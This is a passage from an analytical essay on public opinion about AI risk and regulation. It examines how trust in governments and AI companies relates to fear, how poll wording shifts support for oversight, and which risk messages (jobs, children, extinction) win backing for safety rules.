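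The result also depends on how one measures trust. When Bullock and colleagues used only the general question about trusting governments, the coefficient fell from 0.23 to 0.09 for slowing and from 0.20 to 0.09 for bans. Much of the original result therefore seems to come from the belief that governments have the power to regulate AI. That belief is close to what Witte calls response efficacy, and a person can hold it without thinking politicians are honest.

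### Why a single survey can't show which came first

A correlation of −0.39 between perceived risk and trust in companies is consistent with causation in either direction. Fear may lower trust, as the blame hypothesis predicts, or distrust may increase fear, as Siegrist and Cvetkovich suggest.

A general like or dislike of AI could also shape both perceived risk and trust in the technology. Suppose dislike of AI has a correlation of 0.66 with perceived risk and −0.66 with trust. If neither affected the other, their correlation would be about −0.44 (0.66 × −0.66), close to the −0.43 that Bullock and colleagues found. In *Trust in Risk Regulation* (2005), Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon examined three British datasets on genetically modified food and favoured a similar explanation, in which people's trust in regulators mostly expressed their general attitude to the food.

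Adding more variables to the model doesn't show whether trust affects fear or fear affects trust. The coefficient for trust in companies on support for slowing AI shrinks from −0.27 to −0.14 when the model includes perceived risk. Bullock and colleagues suggest that trust in companies may affect support mostly by changing perceived risk, but the coefficient would also shrink if fear reduced trust and separately increased support for slowing AI.

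The researchers acknowledge that their data can't test cause and effect, which would take an experiment. Interviewing the same people before and after an event like Coxon's resignation would also help, although other news in the same weeks could affect their answers.

### Four combinations of trust

People who fear AI may still want different kinds of protection, depending on whom they trust. The table shows the support for slowing AI that Bullock and colleagues' model, leaving out perceived risk, predicts for each combination of high or low trust in government and companies. High and low mean one standard deviation above and below average, and a score of 0 is average support.

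| | High trust in companies | Low trust in companies |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust in government** | Cooperation and voluntary standards (−0.04) | Binding rules and a public regulator (+0.50) |
| **Low trust in government** | Self-regulation (−0.50) | Independent experts, or a simple ban (+0.04) |

People who trust both government and AI companies have little reason to choose between them, so they may be happy for companies to agree on safety standards with officials and are unlikely to insist on penalties. Those who trust only government are likely to be the strongest supporters of a regulator. In the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), Alvanetta Alexander, a nurse and Democrat, argues that companies left to regulate themselves have mostly served their own interests. Those who trust only companies are likely to see regulation as interference by people who understand the technology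 less well.

People who distrust both the companies and the government are harder to predict. They want the companies controlled but doubt that the government will do it honestly. A simple ban may appeal to some of them because it leaves officials less to decide than a licensing system does, although somebody still has to enforce it. Others may give up on politics altogether. The model's predicted average support could therefore hide strong disagreement within this group.

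Trust in government and trust in companies had a correlation of 0.50 in the 2023 survey. If answers follow bell curves, about two thirds of people would be above average on both or below average on both, and only about one in six would combine above-average trust in government with below-average trust in companies. Average trust was below the middle of the scale for both, so people with above-average trust did not necessarily trust either. In 2026, many people probably distrusted both. If 74% of Americans distrust AI leaders and half trust neither party, between 24% and 50% do both.

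This may be why independent bodies are popular. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, reports an October poll that asked people to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts from outside government and the industry were the most common choice, at 48%. A new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, got 33%. AI companies and an international organisation each got 21%, while 17% trusted none of the options.

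The government looks more popular when poll questions offer fewer options. In the Georgia poll, nearly seven in ten likely voters, including 61% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats, wanted the government to do more to regulate AI rather than leave companies to regulate themselves. Someone who distrusts both could easily choose the government as the lesser evil. Others want the government and the companies to check each other. CBS News found that people doubt companies will manage AI responsibly alone and want them to share the job with government. Julie Durham, a Republican in the Georgia poll, wanted both to be accountable.

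An independent body still needs legal powers, and governments have to grant them. In Slovic's nuclear study, the only good news that substantially raised trust was the creation of a local advisory board of citizens and environmentalists with the authority to close the plant. This suggests that people trust independent bodies when those bodies have the power to stop something. Trust may also depend on who the experts are. Many of the people best qualified to test advanced AI are AI scientists, whom the public finds less trustworthy than other scientists, and some have worked for the companies they would have to inspect.

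The voluntary accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 takes nearly the opposite approach. Trump said it would let the companies "self-police", so it depends heavily on trust in their leaders. About a quarter of Americans trust those leaders, according to Quinnipiac's figures.

### Warnings from people who build AI

Many of the best-known warnings came from people who lead or work for AI companies. Listeners may see such a warning as honest, as marketing or as an attempt to get favourable rules, and this could affect both their fear and their trust.

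The main reason to think a warning is honest is that it seems to go against the speaker's interests. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966) found that a convicted criminal who argued for giving prosecutors more power persuaded students about as well as a prosecutor did, but one who argued for giving them less power was much less persuasive. By the same logic, people should take notice when a chief executive says his product could be dangerous. Tobacco companies did the opposite. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* recalls that cigarette executives met in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research.

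AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy organisation based in Berlin, nevertheless regards the talk of existential risk as a new kind of corporate strategy. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) explains how it might work. Investors who believe AI is immensely powerful and dangerous may conclude that it is very valuable and that only a few companies can build it safely. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, told Axios that the warnings are partly fundraising and partly a way for the companies to justify their existence.

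Some people also suspect that the companies want regulation they can afford and smaller rivals can't. Critics on the left popularised this argument, and the Republicans Ted Cruz and JD Vance have since made versions of it. The argument applies less well to the industry as a whole, since most heads of large technology companies talk mainly about AI's benefits. The warnings are also risky for the companies. Several chief executives privately told Axios they feared that public hostility could grow into a movement to ban AI.

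A company can profit from a sincere warning, so evidence that it benefits doesn't show that its leaders are lying. People who have left a company have less to gain from promoting it, but that may not be enough to convince sceptics. Coxon wrote that his post was not a marketing ploy, but some commentators didn't believe him, according to Interia's Polish news report *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją*.

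Each interpretation should affect listeners differently. Someone who thinks Hubinger is being honest will probably fear AI more. They may also trust his honesty more and Anthropic's competence less, because he admits the company has no alignment plan yet. Someone who hears the warning as marketing will discount the danger and trust the company less. Someone who suspects a bid for favourable rules may accept that AI is dangerous but want people outside the industry to write the rules.

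No poll appears to have asked the public which interpretation it accepts, so the debate consists mostly of commentators' opinions. The September polls show that distrust of AI leaders didn't stop a majority from agreeing with their call to slow down. Many of those people may have already wanted a slowdown, and Coxon or the attack on Hugging Face may have persuaded others. The polls can't show whether the same request would have won more support if it had come only from university scientists.

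No published experiment appears to have varied the source of a warning about catastrophic AI risk, or measured trust in governments and companies after people read one. Researchers have randomly varied whether Americans heard about AI from a scientist or a journalist, but the messages were about AI's effect on the environment. The gap reflects the wider research on public attitudes to AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 works and found that only 12.4%, about 31, used survey experiments. Hardly any of the empirical research dealt with artificial general intelligence, the kind of advanced AI that most of the warnings are about.

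Researchers could fill this gap with a fairly simple experiment. They could give several groups the same warning, attributed in each group to a different source (Amodei, a former employee, a university scientist or a government official), while a control group read nothing. They could then ask everyone how dangerous AI is and how much they trust the government, the companies, AI scientists and the technology. Asking separately about honesty and competence would show whether a company that admits to danger gains trust in one and loses it in the other.

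## How fear turns into support for regulation

People who distrust both the AI companies and the government still have to choose between rules and no rules, and polls repeatedly find that most Americans choose rules. The most detailed recent survey of that choice is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute questioned 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. It weighted them by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. It reports a margin of error of 4.2 points, rather than the 3.1 given by the simple formula, because the heavy weighting makes the 1,007 answers only about as precise as 544 from a simple random sample.

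The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), a press release about earlier surveys, presents the results as proof that voters "want lawmakers to act". The institute both conducts polls and advocates for AI safety policy.

### Standards, a ban or nothing

Three of the June questions each asked voters to choose between two approaches. Under "no regulation", the law would hold users responsible for anything illegal they did with AI and put no new duties on the companies. "Regulatory guardrails" would require companies to build safety measures into their most advanced models, including measures to stop people from using them to make biological weapons and to stop the models from escaping human control. A "ban" would make it illegal to build anything more powerful than today's systems until research had proved it safe.

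Voters preferred guardrails to no regulation by 78% to 8%, guardrails to a ban by 66% to 21%, and a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. These answers are consistent with a public that ranks guardrails first, a ban second and no regulation last. Support for the ban, described in the same words each time, was 63% when the alternative was no regulation but 21% when it was guardrails, so supporters and opponents of a ban could each quote a figure that suits their case.

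The same thing happened with data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. The institute asked respondents about banning new ones in their own community.

| Choice offered | Ban | Allow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, or allow with no rules for AI | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Ban, or allow with guardrails for AI | 38% | 47% | 15% |

Adding guardrails to the alternative reduced support for the ban by a third. In net terms, the regulated option gained the 21% who had accepted unregulated data centres, 19 points from the ban and 7 points from people who had been unsure. The shift was almost the same among Democrats, Republicans and independents. So at least some people who tell a pollster they want to ban something are rejecting the alternative on offer, and would accept less than a ban.

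It is less clear what they were objecting to. The guardrails in the question covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and help for workers who lose their jobs. None of these would make a data centre quieter or reduce its electricity use. Local opposition also seems to have separate causes. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that 61% of Americans opposed a data centre near their home in June and July, up 12 points in four months. Over the same period, the share who thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI stayed at 68%. If fear of AI were driving both opinions, they should have moved together.

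### How firm the majority is

The institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% to 78%.

| Question | For oversight | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| A bill requiring safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review, or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
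| Required review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| Standards led by government, or by companies | 62% | 24% |
| Federal testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% |

The 8% who chose no regulation are a poor measure of the opposition, because few critics of AI regulation ask for no rules at all. When the alternative was something a technology company might propose, such as voluntary review or standards written by the industry, 19% to 24% chose it, though more than twice as many still chose oversight each time.

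Party made little difference. 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferred guardrails to no regulation. The party gap that Roniger found appears only faintly, with 67% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans preferring government-led standards. The gap is reversed on national security testing, which 56% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans favoured. That question described tests the federal government was already arranging with AI companies, and some Democrats may have been reluctant to give the Trump administration more influence over those companies, whatever they thought of testing. Age mattered more than party on whether review should be required or voluntary, with only 50% of voters under 35 preferring required review.

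An advocate's survey needs checking against others, but the AI Policy Institute's descriptions of its findings are probably a bigger problem than its choice of respondents. In 2023 it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions, and it reports that the results were close. The institute writes that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but its full questionnaire, *AI Toplines* (2026), included no counterarguments when it asked respondents to choose among guardrails, a ban and no regulation. The guardrails option mentioned biological weapons but no costs. The institute also claims in a chart heading in the report that every oversight measure tested "clears 65%" among Republicans, but in the same survey 62% of Republicans preferred required review and 49% supported shared international standards.

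Other pollsters have nevertheless found majorities at least as large. In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. Very few people want no rules. *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports that 8.7% of adults in a June survey by the polling company Verasight wanted policymakers to do nothing about AI. *Proceed with Caution*, from the think tank Third Way, found that the share who thought no regulation was needed ranged from 3% of daily AI users to 6% of non-users, so the institute's 8% is, if anything, a little high.

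### How wording raises and lowers support

The institute's highest figures came from statements that people could agree or disagree with. In its polling, 86% agreed that "there should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems", and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Questions of this kind are prone to what survey researchers call acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement one hears. In an American experiment that Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser reported in 1981, about 60% of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, while 57% of a comparable group agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals.

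Survey respondents are most prone to agree with a statement by default when it sounds reasonable and they haven't thought about it much, and an off switch for AI sounds very reasonable. Respondents were not told who would control the switch, how it would work or what would happen to a hospital that depended on the system. Another statement combined the claim that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI with the claim that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. The 84% who agreed may include people who think the risk is small but see no harm in Congress looking into it.

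82% agreed with the statement that companies should not build more powerful systems until they had shown them to be safe. A ban with a similar condition got 63% support when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% when the alternative was guardrails. The wording explains some of the gap, because "smarter than humans" is a higher bar than "more powerful than today's systems", and a "ban" sounds harsher than "should not build". But the fall from 82% to 21% is too large to ignore when someone quotes the 82% as support for stopping.

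Support also depends on whether people are told about a measure's drawbacks. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from the American advocacy group Demand Progress, asked registered voters whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them. The question mentioned no drawbacks, and 79% answered yes and 10% no. The AI Policy Institute asked about a milder measure, a bill requiring tests before release, but added that opponents thought it would slow innovation and give the government too much control. Support was 71% and opposition 13%. Among the measures the institute presented with arguments on both sides, shared safety standards with other countries had the lowest support, at 55%. The opposing argument was that China would carry on developing AI without restrictions.

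The downside that pollsters mention most often is slower development. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) lists a 2025 Gallup survey in which 97% of Americans agreed that AI safety should be subject to rules, and 80% wanted rules for safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. But a majority in the Reuters/Ipsos poll welcomed a slowdown, so Quinnipiac's phrase "even if it slows down AI development" may have attracted as many people as it put off. Naming something respondents would miss, such as a cheap chatbot or an earlier treatment for a disease they have, would be a harder test of support.

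Measured support also depends on the answer format. Verasight let people tick as many AI policies as they liked, and the most popular, a tax on AI with the proceeds paid out to the public, got only 39.9%. People who leave a box empty may have no objection to the policy, since they may be ticking only their favourites or have stopped reading. This format therefore makes support look low, whereas asking people if they agree with a single statement makes it look high.

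Across all these changes of wording, respondents still prefer some binding oversight to none. The polls are much weaker evidence of support for any particular rule, and weaker still for a ban.

### An experiment on a danger people share

The polls show that most people want rules for AI, but they don't establish that fear is the reason. Bullock and colleagues found only a correlation between perceived risk and support for restrictions, Hoes and Gilardi's article reports no effects on policy views, and Roniger's result is tentative. The best experiment on a related question is about a smaller danger, that AI could make teenagers worse at thinking for themselves.

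In Experiment 1 of *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026) recruited 993 American parents of teenagers. They told all of them that AI helps students with writing and language tasks while they are using it. They also warned 482 of the parents, chosen at random, that high school students who had used AI without restrictions in a field experiment scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning when they later took a test without it.

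The researchers then measured how much parents wanted the technology for their own child. Each parent named the most they would pay for a three-month, $60 subscription to a leading AI model. A computer then drew a random sum. Parents who had named more than that sum got the subscription, and the others got the money. This procedure gives parents a reason to answer honestly, because a parent who exaggerates may end up with a subscription in place of money they would have preferred. Parents named a separate price for each of four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the other teenagers in their state used AI.

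Parents who read the warning went from thinking that AI improves reasoning to thinking that it harms it, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations from the control group. But the warning made practically no difference to what they would pay. Other families' behaviour mattered far more, and parents offered over 60% more when 80% of teenagers used AI than when 20% did.

The warning did change what parents wanted for everyone. In the control group, 44% would have preferred that no student could use AI and that all learned as before, compared with 57% of parents who read about the risk. The 13-point difference has a margin of error of about 6 points.

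Bursztyn and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off. Suppose a parent thinks that using AI puts a child 5 points ahead of classmates who don't use it, that not using it puts the child 5 points behind classmates who do, and that using it leads to a loss of skills worth 1 point.

| | Classmates don't use AI | Classmates use AI |
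|---|---|---|
| **My child doesn't use AI** | 0 | −5 |
| **My child uses AI** | 5 − 1 = 4 | −1 |

Using AI is better by 4 whatever the classmates do, so the parent allows it. If everyone reasons this way, everyone ends up at −1, and a ban that returned them all to 0 would be worth 1. Now suppose the parent reads the warning and puts the harm from lost skills at 3. Using AI is still better by 2, so the parent still allows it, but a ban that binds everyone is now worth 3 instead of 1.

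This fits what some of the parents wrote. When asked why they let their child use AI while supporting a ban, about 20% mentioned the fear of falling behind, the most common reason. But in this example the price parents would pay should have fallen from 4 to 2, and it did not fall in the experiment. Perhaps parents thought one more subscription would make little difference, since nearly 93% of the teenagers had already used AI. A later experiment used a stronger warning, which cited a report that drew on many studies. That warning did lower what parents would pay, although they still offered more when more of the other teenagers used AI.

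Another possible explanation is that warnings change stated opinions more easily than decisions with real consequences, as the climate study by Vlasceanu and colleagues suggested. Parents who named a price stood to gain or lose real money, while their answers about a world without AI in schools had no consequences for them. Parents who had just read about a harm may also have guessed which answer the researchers expected. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give parents' answers about a ban real consequences, for instance by letting them vote on a rule that their own school would then enforce.

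Bursztyn and colleagues studied the risk of losing skills rather than the risk of catastrophe, and they measured beliefs about that risk rather than fear. Still, the reasoning should apply more strongly to extinction. A parent who keeps a child away from AI at least protects that child's skills. Someone who gives up a chatbot because it might lead to superintelligence loses a useful tool and hardly changes the danger, since the companies will keep serving their other customers. Only a rule that binds the companies would help. People can therefore use AI every day, believe Hubinger's warning and want strict regulation without contradicting themselves. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" made a similar argument about companies and countries.

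### Fear and the judgement that rules are too weak

If fear leads people to support regulation, it may be by convincing them that existing rules are too weak. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, looked for this kind of link in a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany. The German government commissioned the survey in June 2023, when the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal.

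They used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each variable to the variables that help to predict it (its "parents"). The network treats the probability of any combination of answers as a product,

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ),

where each factor is the probability of one answer given the answers to its parents. A missing arrow is informative, because it means that one answer adds nothing to the prediction of another once the variables between them are known.

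In the German data, the fear that AI will become uncontrollable was linked to support for legal requirements only indirectly, through people's opinion of the planned European rules. Of those who strongly agreed that AI could become uncontrollable, 48% thought the rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. Opinion of the rules was in turn the best predictor of support for legal requirements.

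| Opinion of the planned EU rules | Share of people | Support legal requirements for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not strict enough | 32% | 93% |
| Appropriate | 49% | 92% |
| Too strict | 11% | 73% |
| Don't know | 8% | 88% |

Cremaschi and colleagues calculate that this opinion explains 32.9% of the variance in support, ahead of party preference (13.4%) and having seen news about AI (12.3%). The 32.9% still shows which predictor matters most, but it is probably a share of only the variation that the network can predict, which is a small part of the whole. It can't be a share of all the differences between individuals. About 90% of people supported legal requirements, which gives a total variance of 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09, and the variance between the four groups in the table is only about 0.004, or less than 5% of that.

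Fear makes little difference to whether people want some regulation. Combining the probabilities at each step from fear to support gives support of about 91% among people who strongly agreed that AI could become uncontrollable and 88% among those who strongly disagreed. Because about nine in ten people already want some law, fear can't raise support much. It can have more effect on how strict they want the law to be, where the most and least fearful differed by about 30 points.

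The network can't prove that fear comes first, because the survey questioned each person only once and the researchers ruled out some arrows in advance, such as any from opinions about regulation back to age or politics. Thinking the rules are weak may itself make people more afraid. Only 23% had heard of the EU's plans, so many answers about whether those plans were strict enough probably expressed a general feeling about AI. In that case, the opinion would be more another sign of the same unease than a step between fear and support.

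### Beyond the United States

Another survey of Germans three months later found a much smaller majority. In September 2023, Vesely and Kim (2024), in *Survey evidence on public support for AI safety oversight*, asked 1,430 people in Germany and 1,434 in Spain: "Do you support much stricter regulatory oversight over safety of commercial artificial intelligence research?" Support was 62.2% in Germany and 63.5% in Spain. About one in ten people in each country were opposed, and the rest took neither side. The samples came from commercial panels, which may explain part of the drop from 90%. The question may also have lowered support, because "much stricter" oversight is a stronger demand than "legal requirements", and people could choose a middle answer.

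Newer evidence covers more countries and shows how people choose between goals. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, using online panels. They ran a conjoint experiment, in which participants compare invented proposals whose features the researchers vary at random. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from harm by AI or to strengthen innovation, was written by either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Participants saw nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI at work, in policing and in war, after reading about the benefits and risks in each area.

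The features varied independently, so the researchers could measure each one's effect by comparing how often people chose proposals with and without it. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. This understates the preference, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same aim and people had to choose on other grounds. Where the aims differed, the gap must have been about 12 / 0.57 = 21 points, so people chose the safety proposal roughly 61% of the time. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as strong.

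The 61% majority is much smaller than the 78% to 8% split on the AI Policy Institute's first choice, but it is probably a better guide for governments to what people will accept. Here the question presented innovation as a respectable goal and spelled out its benefits, rather than treating it as the absence of rules. Careless answers may explain some of the difference, since 39% of participants failed a demanding attention check, but the results were only slightly stronger among those who passed.

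The table shows each country's average agreement that AI requires regulation, from 1 to 7, and what its people preferred.

| Country | Agreement | Aim | Author | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | No clear preference | Government | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Government | International |
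| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |

Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, but showed no clear preference for safety over innovation. So we can't tell from general support for regulation what people want it to achieve. The figures for India and South Africa are less certain than their sample sizes of over 2,000 suggest. Few people with little education took part, so the researchers had to count some of them as 16 or 17 people each. As a result, each country's sample is only about as informative as a simple random sample of 300 people.

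People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity preferred safety more strongly, as Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted before collecting the data. They were also more likely to think that AI requires regulation, whereas left-right ideology and trust in government made no detectable difference. This agrees with the American finding that perceived risk predicts support better than trust does. But this part of the study is correlational, like the other studies, because the researchers randomised the proposals and not the participants' views of AI. Participants who saw AI as a risk to society also may not have had extinction in mind.

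Support for regulation seems to depend on what people fear. In Vesely and Kim's surveys, people who generally avoid risks were more in favour of much stricter oversight, but those who expected AI to replace many workers in their own occupation were slightly less in favour, though this relationship was only marginally significant in Spain. Vesely and Kim suggest that such workers may think safety rules would make AI more trustworthy, so employers would adopt it faster. These workers may also want laws that protect jobs directly and worry that a debate about safety would draw attention away from those laws.

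## Which descriptions of the risk win support for safety rules

People who fear losing their jobs to AI may want different laws from people who fear extinction, so campaigners have to choose which danger to describe first. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages about six dangers in a survey of 1,063 Americans. Messages about jobs and children scored highest, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. The researchers concluded that extinction warnings are a poor way to build public pressure for AI rules, and that campaigners should begin with harms people already recognise. Their ranking is fairly convincing, but a low rank doesn't show that extinction warnings fail to persuade people.

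### A contest between 18 messages

The Seismic Foundation ran the test with the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Respondents came from five online panels, and the researchers weighted them by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote.

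The researchers used maximum difference scaling, in which people compare messages instead of rating them one at a time. People who rate messages separately can give all of them high marks, which makes it hard to tell which they prefer. Each person in the study saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each.

A simple score for each message is

score = (times picked best − times picked worst) / times shown.

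The score is 1 if people pick the message as best every time they see it, and −1 if they always pick it as worst. Each person saw 15 × 4 = 60 messages, so each of the 18 appeared about 3.3 times per person and about 3,543 times in the whole survey. Suppose people picked a message about jobs as best 1,300 times and as worst 600 times. Its score would be (1,300 − 600) / 3,543 = 0.20. A message about extinction with those counts reversed would score −0.20.

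With so many comparisons, chance error in a message's score is only about 0.02 in either direction, or somewhat more because each person answered 15 times. A bigger problem is that each theme had only three messages, a tiny sample of what someone could say about it, so one bad message can lower the theme's average. This happened with mental health, where people disliked the line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". Without that line, the theme's average rises to zero. Better-written messages about extinction might have raised that theme's average too.

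Existential risk consistently ranked low, though, coming last or second to last in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who placed it fourth of six themes. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to messages about inequality, while messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People over 65 with adult children were especially moved by messages about children and jobs.

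### What last place means

People pick one best and one worst message from every set of four, so the picks cancel out and the average score of the 18 messages is about zero. Some messages must therefore score below zero, even if people find all of them persuasive. Suppose the strongest message would raise a reader's support for a safety law by 10 points and the weakest by 8. If everyone noticed this difference, the strongest would score 1 and the weakest −1, even though the weakest is 80% as effective.

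The test also had no control group, so it can't show whether any of the messages changed anyone's mind. Roniger's Oxford experiment had one, and all three of her articles about catastrophic risk raised support for regulation. The frightening article had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. Both the frightening and the hopeful articles also made readers more likely to look for information about AI risks and discuss them, which are small steps towards political action. Her results are tentative, and a full article can explain more than a one-line message, but the experiment suggests that an extinction warning can win support even if people would rank it last.

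A compelling message also does not necessarily lead to action. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. The highest-scoring theme may therefore be one that people try to deal with alone.

### Whether extinction warnings fail to mobilise

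Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons to think that extinction warnings don't mobilise people. First, they argue that people push away reminders of death. This claim comes from terror management theory, whose best-known findings have failed to replicate. Second, they argue that people underestimate exponential growth, so they find it hard to believe that AI could improve as fast as the warnings suggest. Third, people respond more to information they can relate to their own lives (the self-reference effect), and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred all this from research on other topics and have no direct experimental evidence that it applies to AI.

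They also discuss an apparent counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion although no full-scale nuclear war had ever happened. They argue that this was because audiences knew about Hiroshima, and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, people find an abstract catastrophe easier to take seriously after a smaller version has occurred. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face may have had this effect for loss of control, but it came nine months after their test.

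The figures on Google searches are weaker evidence. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed low even after the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, while searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after news of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, and the lawsuit that followed. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at about the same time. But people may search for a news story without wanting to do anything about it, and someone worried about superintelligence has little reason to search for "AI extinction".

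Social Change Lab, an organisation that studies social movements, came closer to measuring action in a randomised, preregistered trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes message experiments with eight groups each. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder, reports an index of how willing people were to act after reading about different harms. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

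Extinction again came last, in a different country and with a different method. The index probably measures each harm against the strongest one, since environmental harms scored exactly 100. Extinction's score of 14 therefore doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act, and it doesn't show how reading about extinction compared with reading nothing.

Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence of support than a stated intention. However, the essay gives only the total, not the share for each harm. If the trial kept the planned eight groups, each had about 433 people. At a signing rate of 25%, two groups would have to differ by about 6 percentage points to make chance an unlikely explanation, so the trial could easily have missed modest differences between the harms.

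The essay also compares about 300 people at a London protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, with more than 1,800 signatures on a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. The comparison is unfair because signing a petition takes a minute, while attending a protest can take a day. People near a proposed data centre also have a specific project to oppose and a local council that can stop it, so efficacy, in Witte's sense, may explain the greater response as much as the harm itself does.

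According to the same essay, ControlAI, a small campaign group, used the extinction argument to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures. Extinction may therefore be a poor opening for a mass campaign but a good one for politicians, who have time to hear the whole argument and the power to act on it.

Trippenbach and colleagues also wrote in November 2025 that there was no strong evidence of growing concern about existential risk. But YouGov's repeated question shows that liberals have become much more worried about AI ending humanity since 2023, while conservatives' concern has barely changed. With only two readings, we can't tell when the rise happened, so the researchers may have been right at the time.

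Even the earlier trend is unclear. Trippenbach and colleagues cite Seismic's 2025 survey and others as evidence that concern about loss of control had held steady at around 60%, but *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites Seismic's survey of five countries as evidence of a fall from 67% to 36% in two years. Such a large gap is more likely to come from differences in question wording than from a sudden loss of fear.

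### Messages that change support for rules

In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko (2025) tested experimentally whether reading about job loss raises support for regulation. Some participants read about how technology would affect routine, repetitive work, and others about how it would affect white-collar work. A placebo group read neither text. Heinrich and Witko expected both texts to raise support for regulation, especially among people who did the kind of work described.

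On average the texts made only a modest difference, but they had a strong effect on people who knew more about technology, perhaps because those people could more easily see how AI might do the work described. Jobs were the most successful theme in Seismic's contest, yet information about job losses barely changed most people's views on regulation. Perhaps most people had already heard that AI threatens jobs and had taken this into account.

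People also seem to respond to what happens to workers in general, not only to themselves. Heinrich, Archer and Witko, in *Artificial Intelligence May Let Firms Struggle or Thrive*, ran two further survey experiments and concluded that what happens to workers affects people's views on policy. Campaigners could therefore use a message about jobs to reach people who feel secure in their own.

But Vesely and Kim's results on threatened occupations suggest that a worker who wants protection from AI may have no interest in tests for dangerous capabilities. A campaign about jobs could therefore win retraining schemes or a tax on automation that do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

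Emphasizing job losses could also do political harm. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* describes a study by Andreas Raff of the University of Vienna, Christoph Fuchs and others. Raff warns that a public debate dominated by job losses can have unintended side effects for democracy. If people who hear that AI will take their jobs also lose faith in democratic government, they may become less willing to trust a public regulator to handle the problem.

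Messages about children are more promising, at least for winning support for rules about children. Bursztyn and colleagues found that a warning about teenagers' reasoning made more parents prefer that no student use AI. In Seismic's test, messages about children also varied least in effectiveness, so their wording mattered less.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that support for protecting children will lead to broader rules. A law written after a chatbot harms a teenager could require companies to test their systems before release, submit to independent audits and accept legal liability. Regulators could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks. The researchers compare this to how air quality, biodiversity and energy security became one political cause called "the environment". They admit that this might not happen, because lawmakers could stop at age limits for chatbots, which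 would not prevent an AI system from escaping its developers' control.

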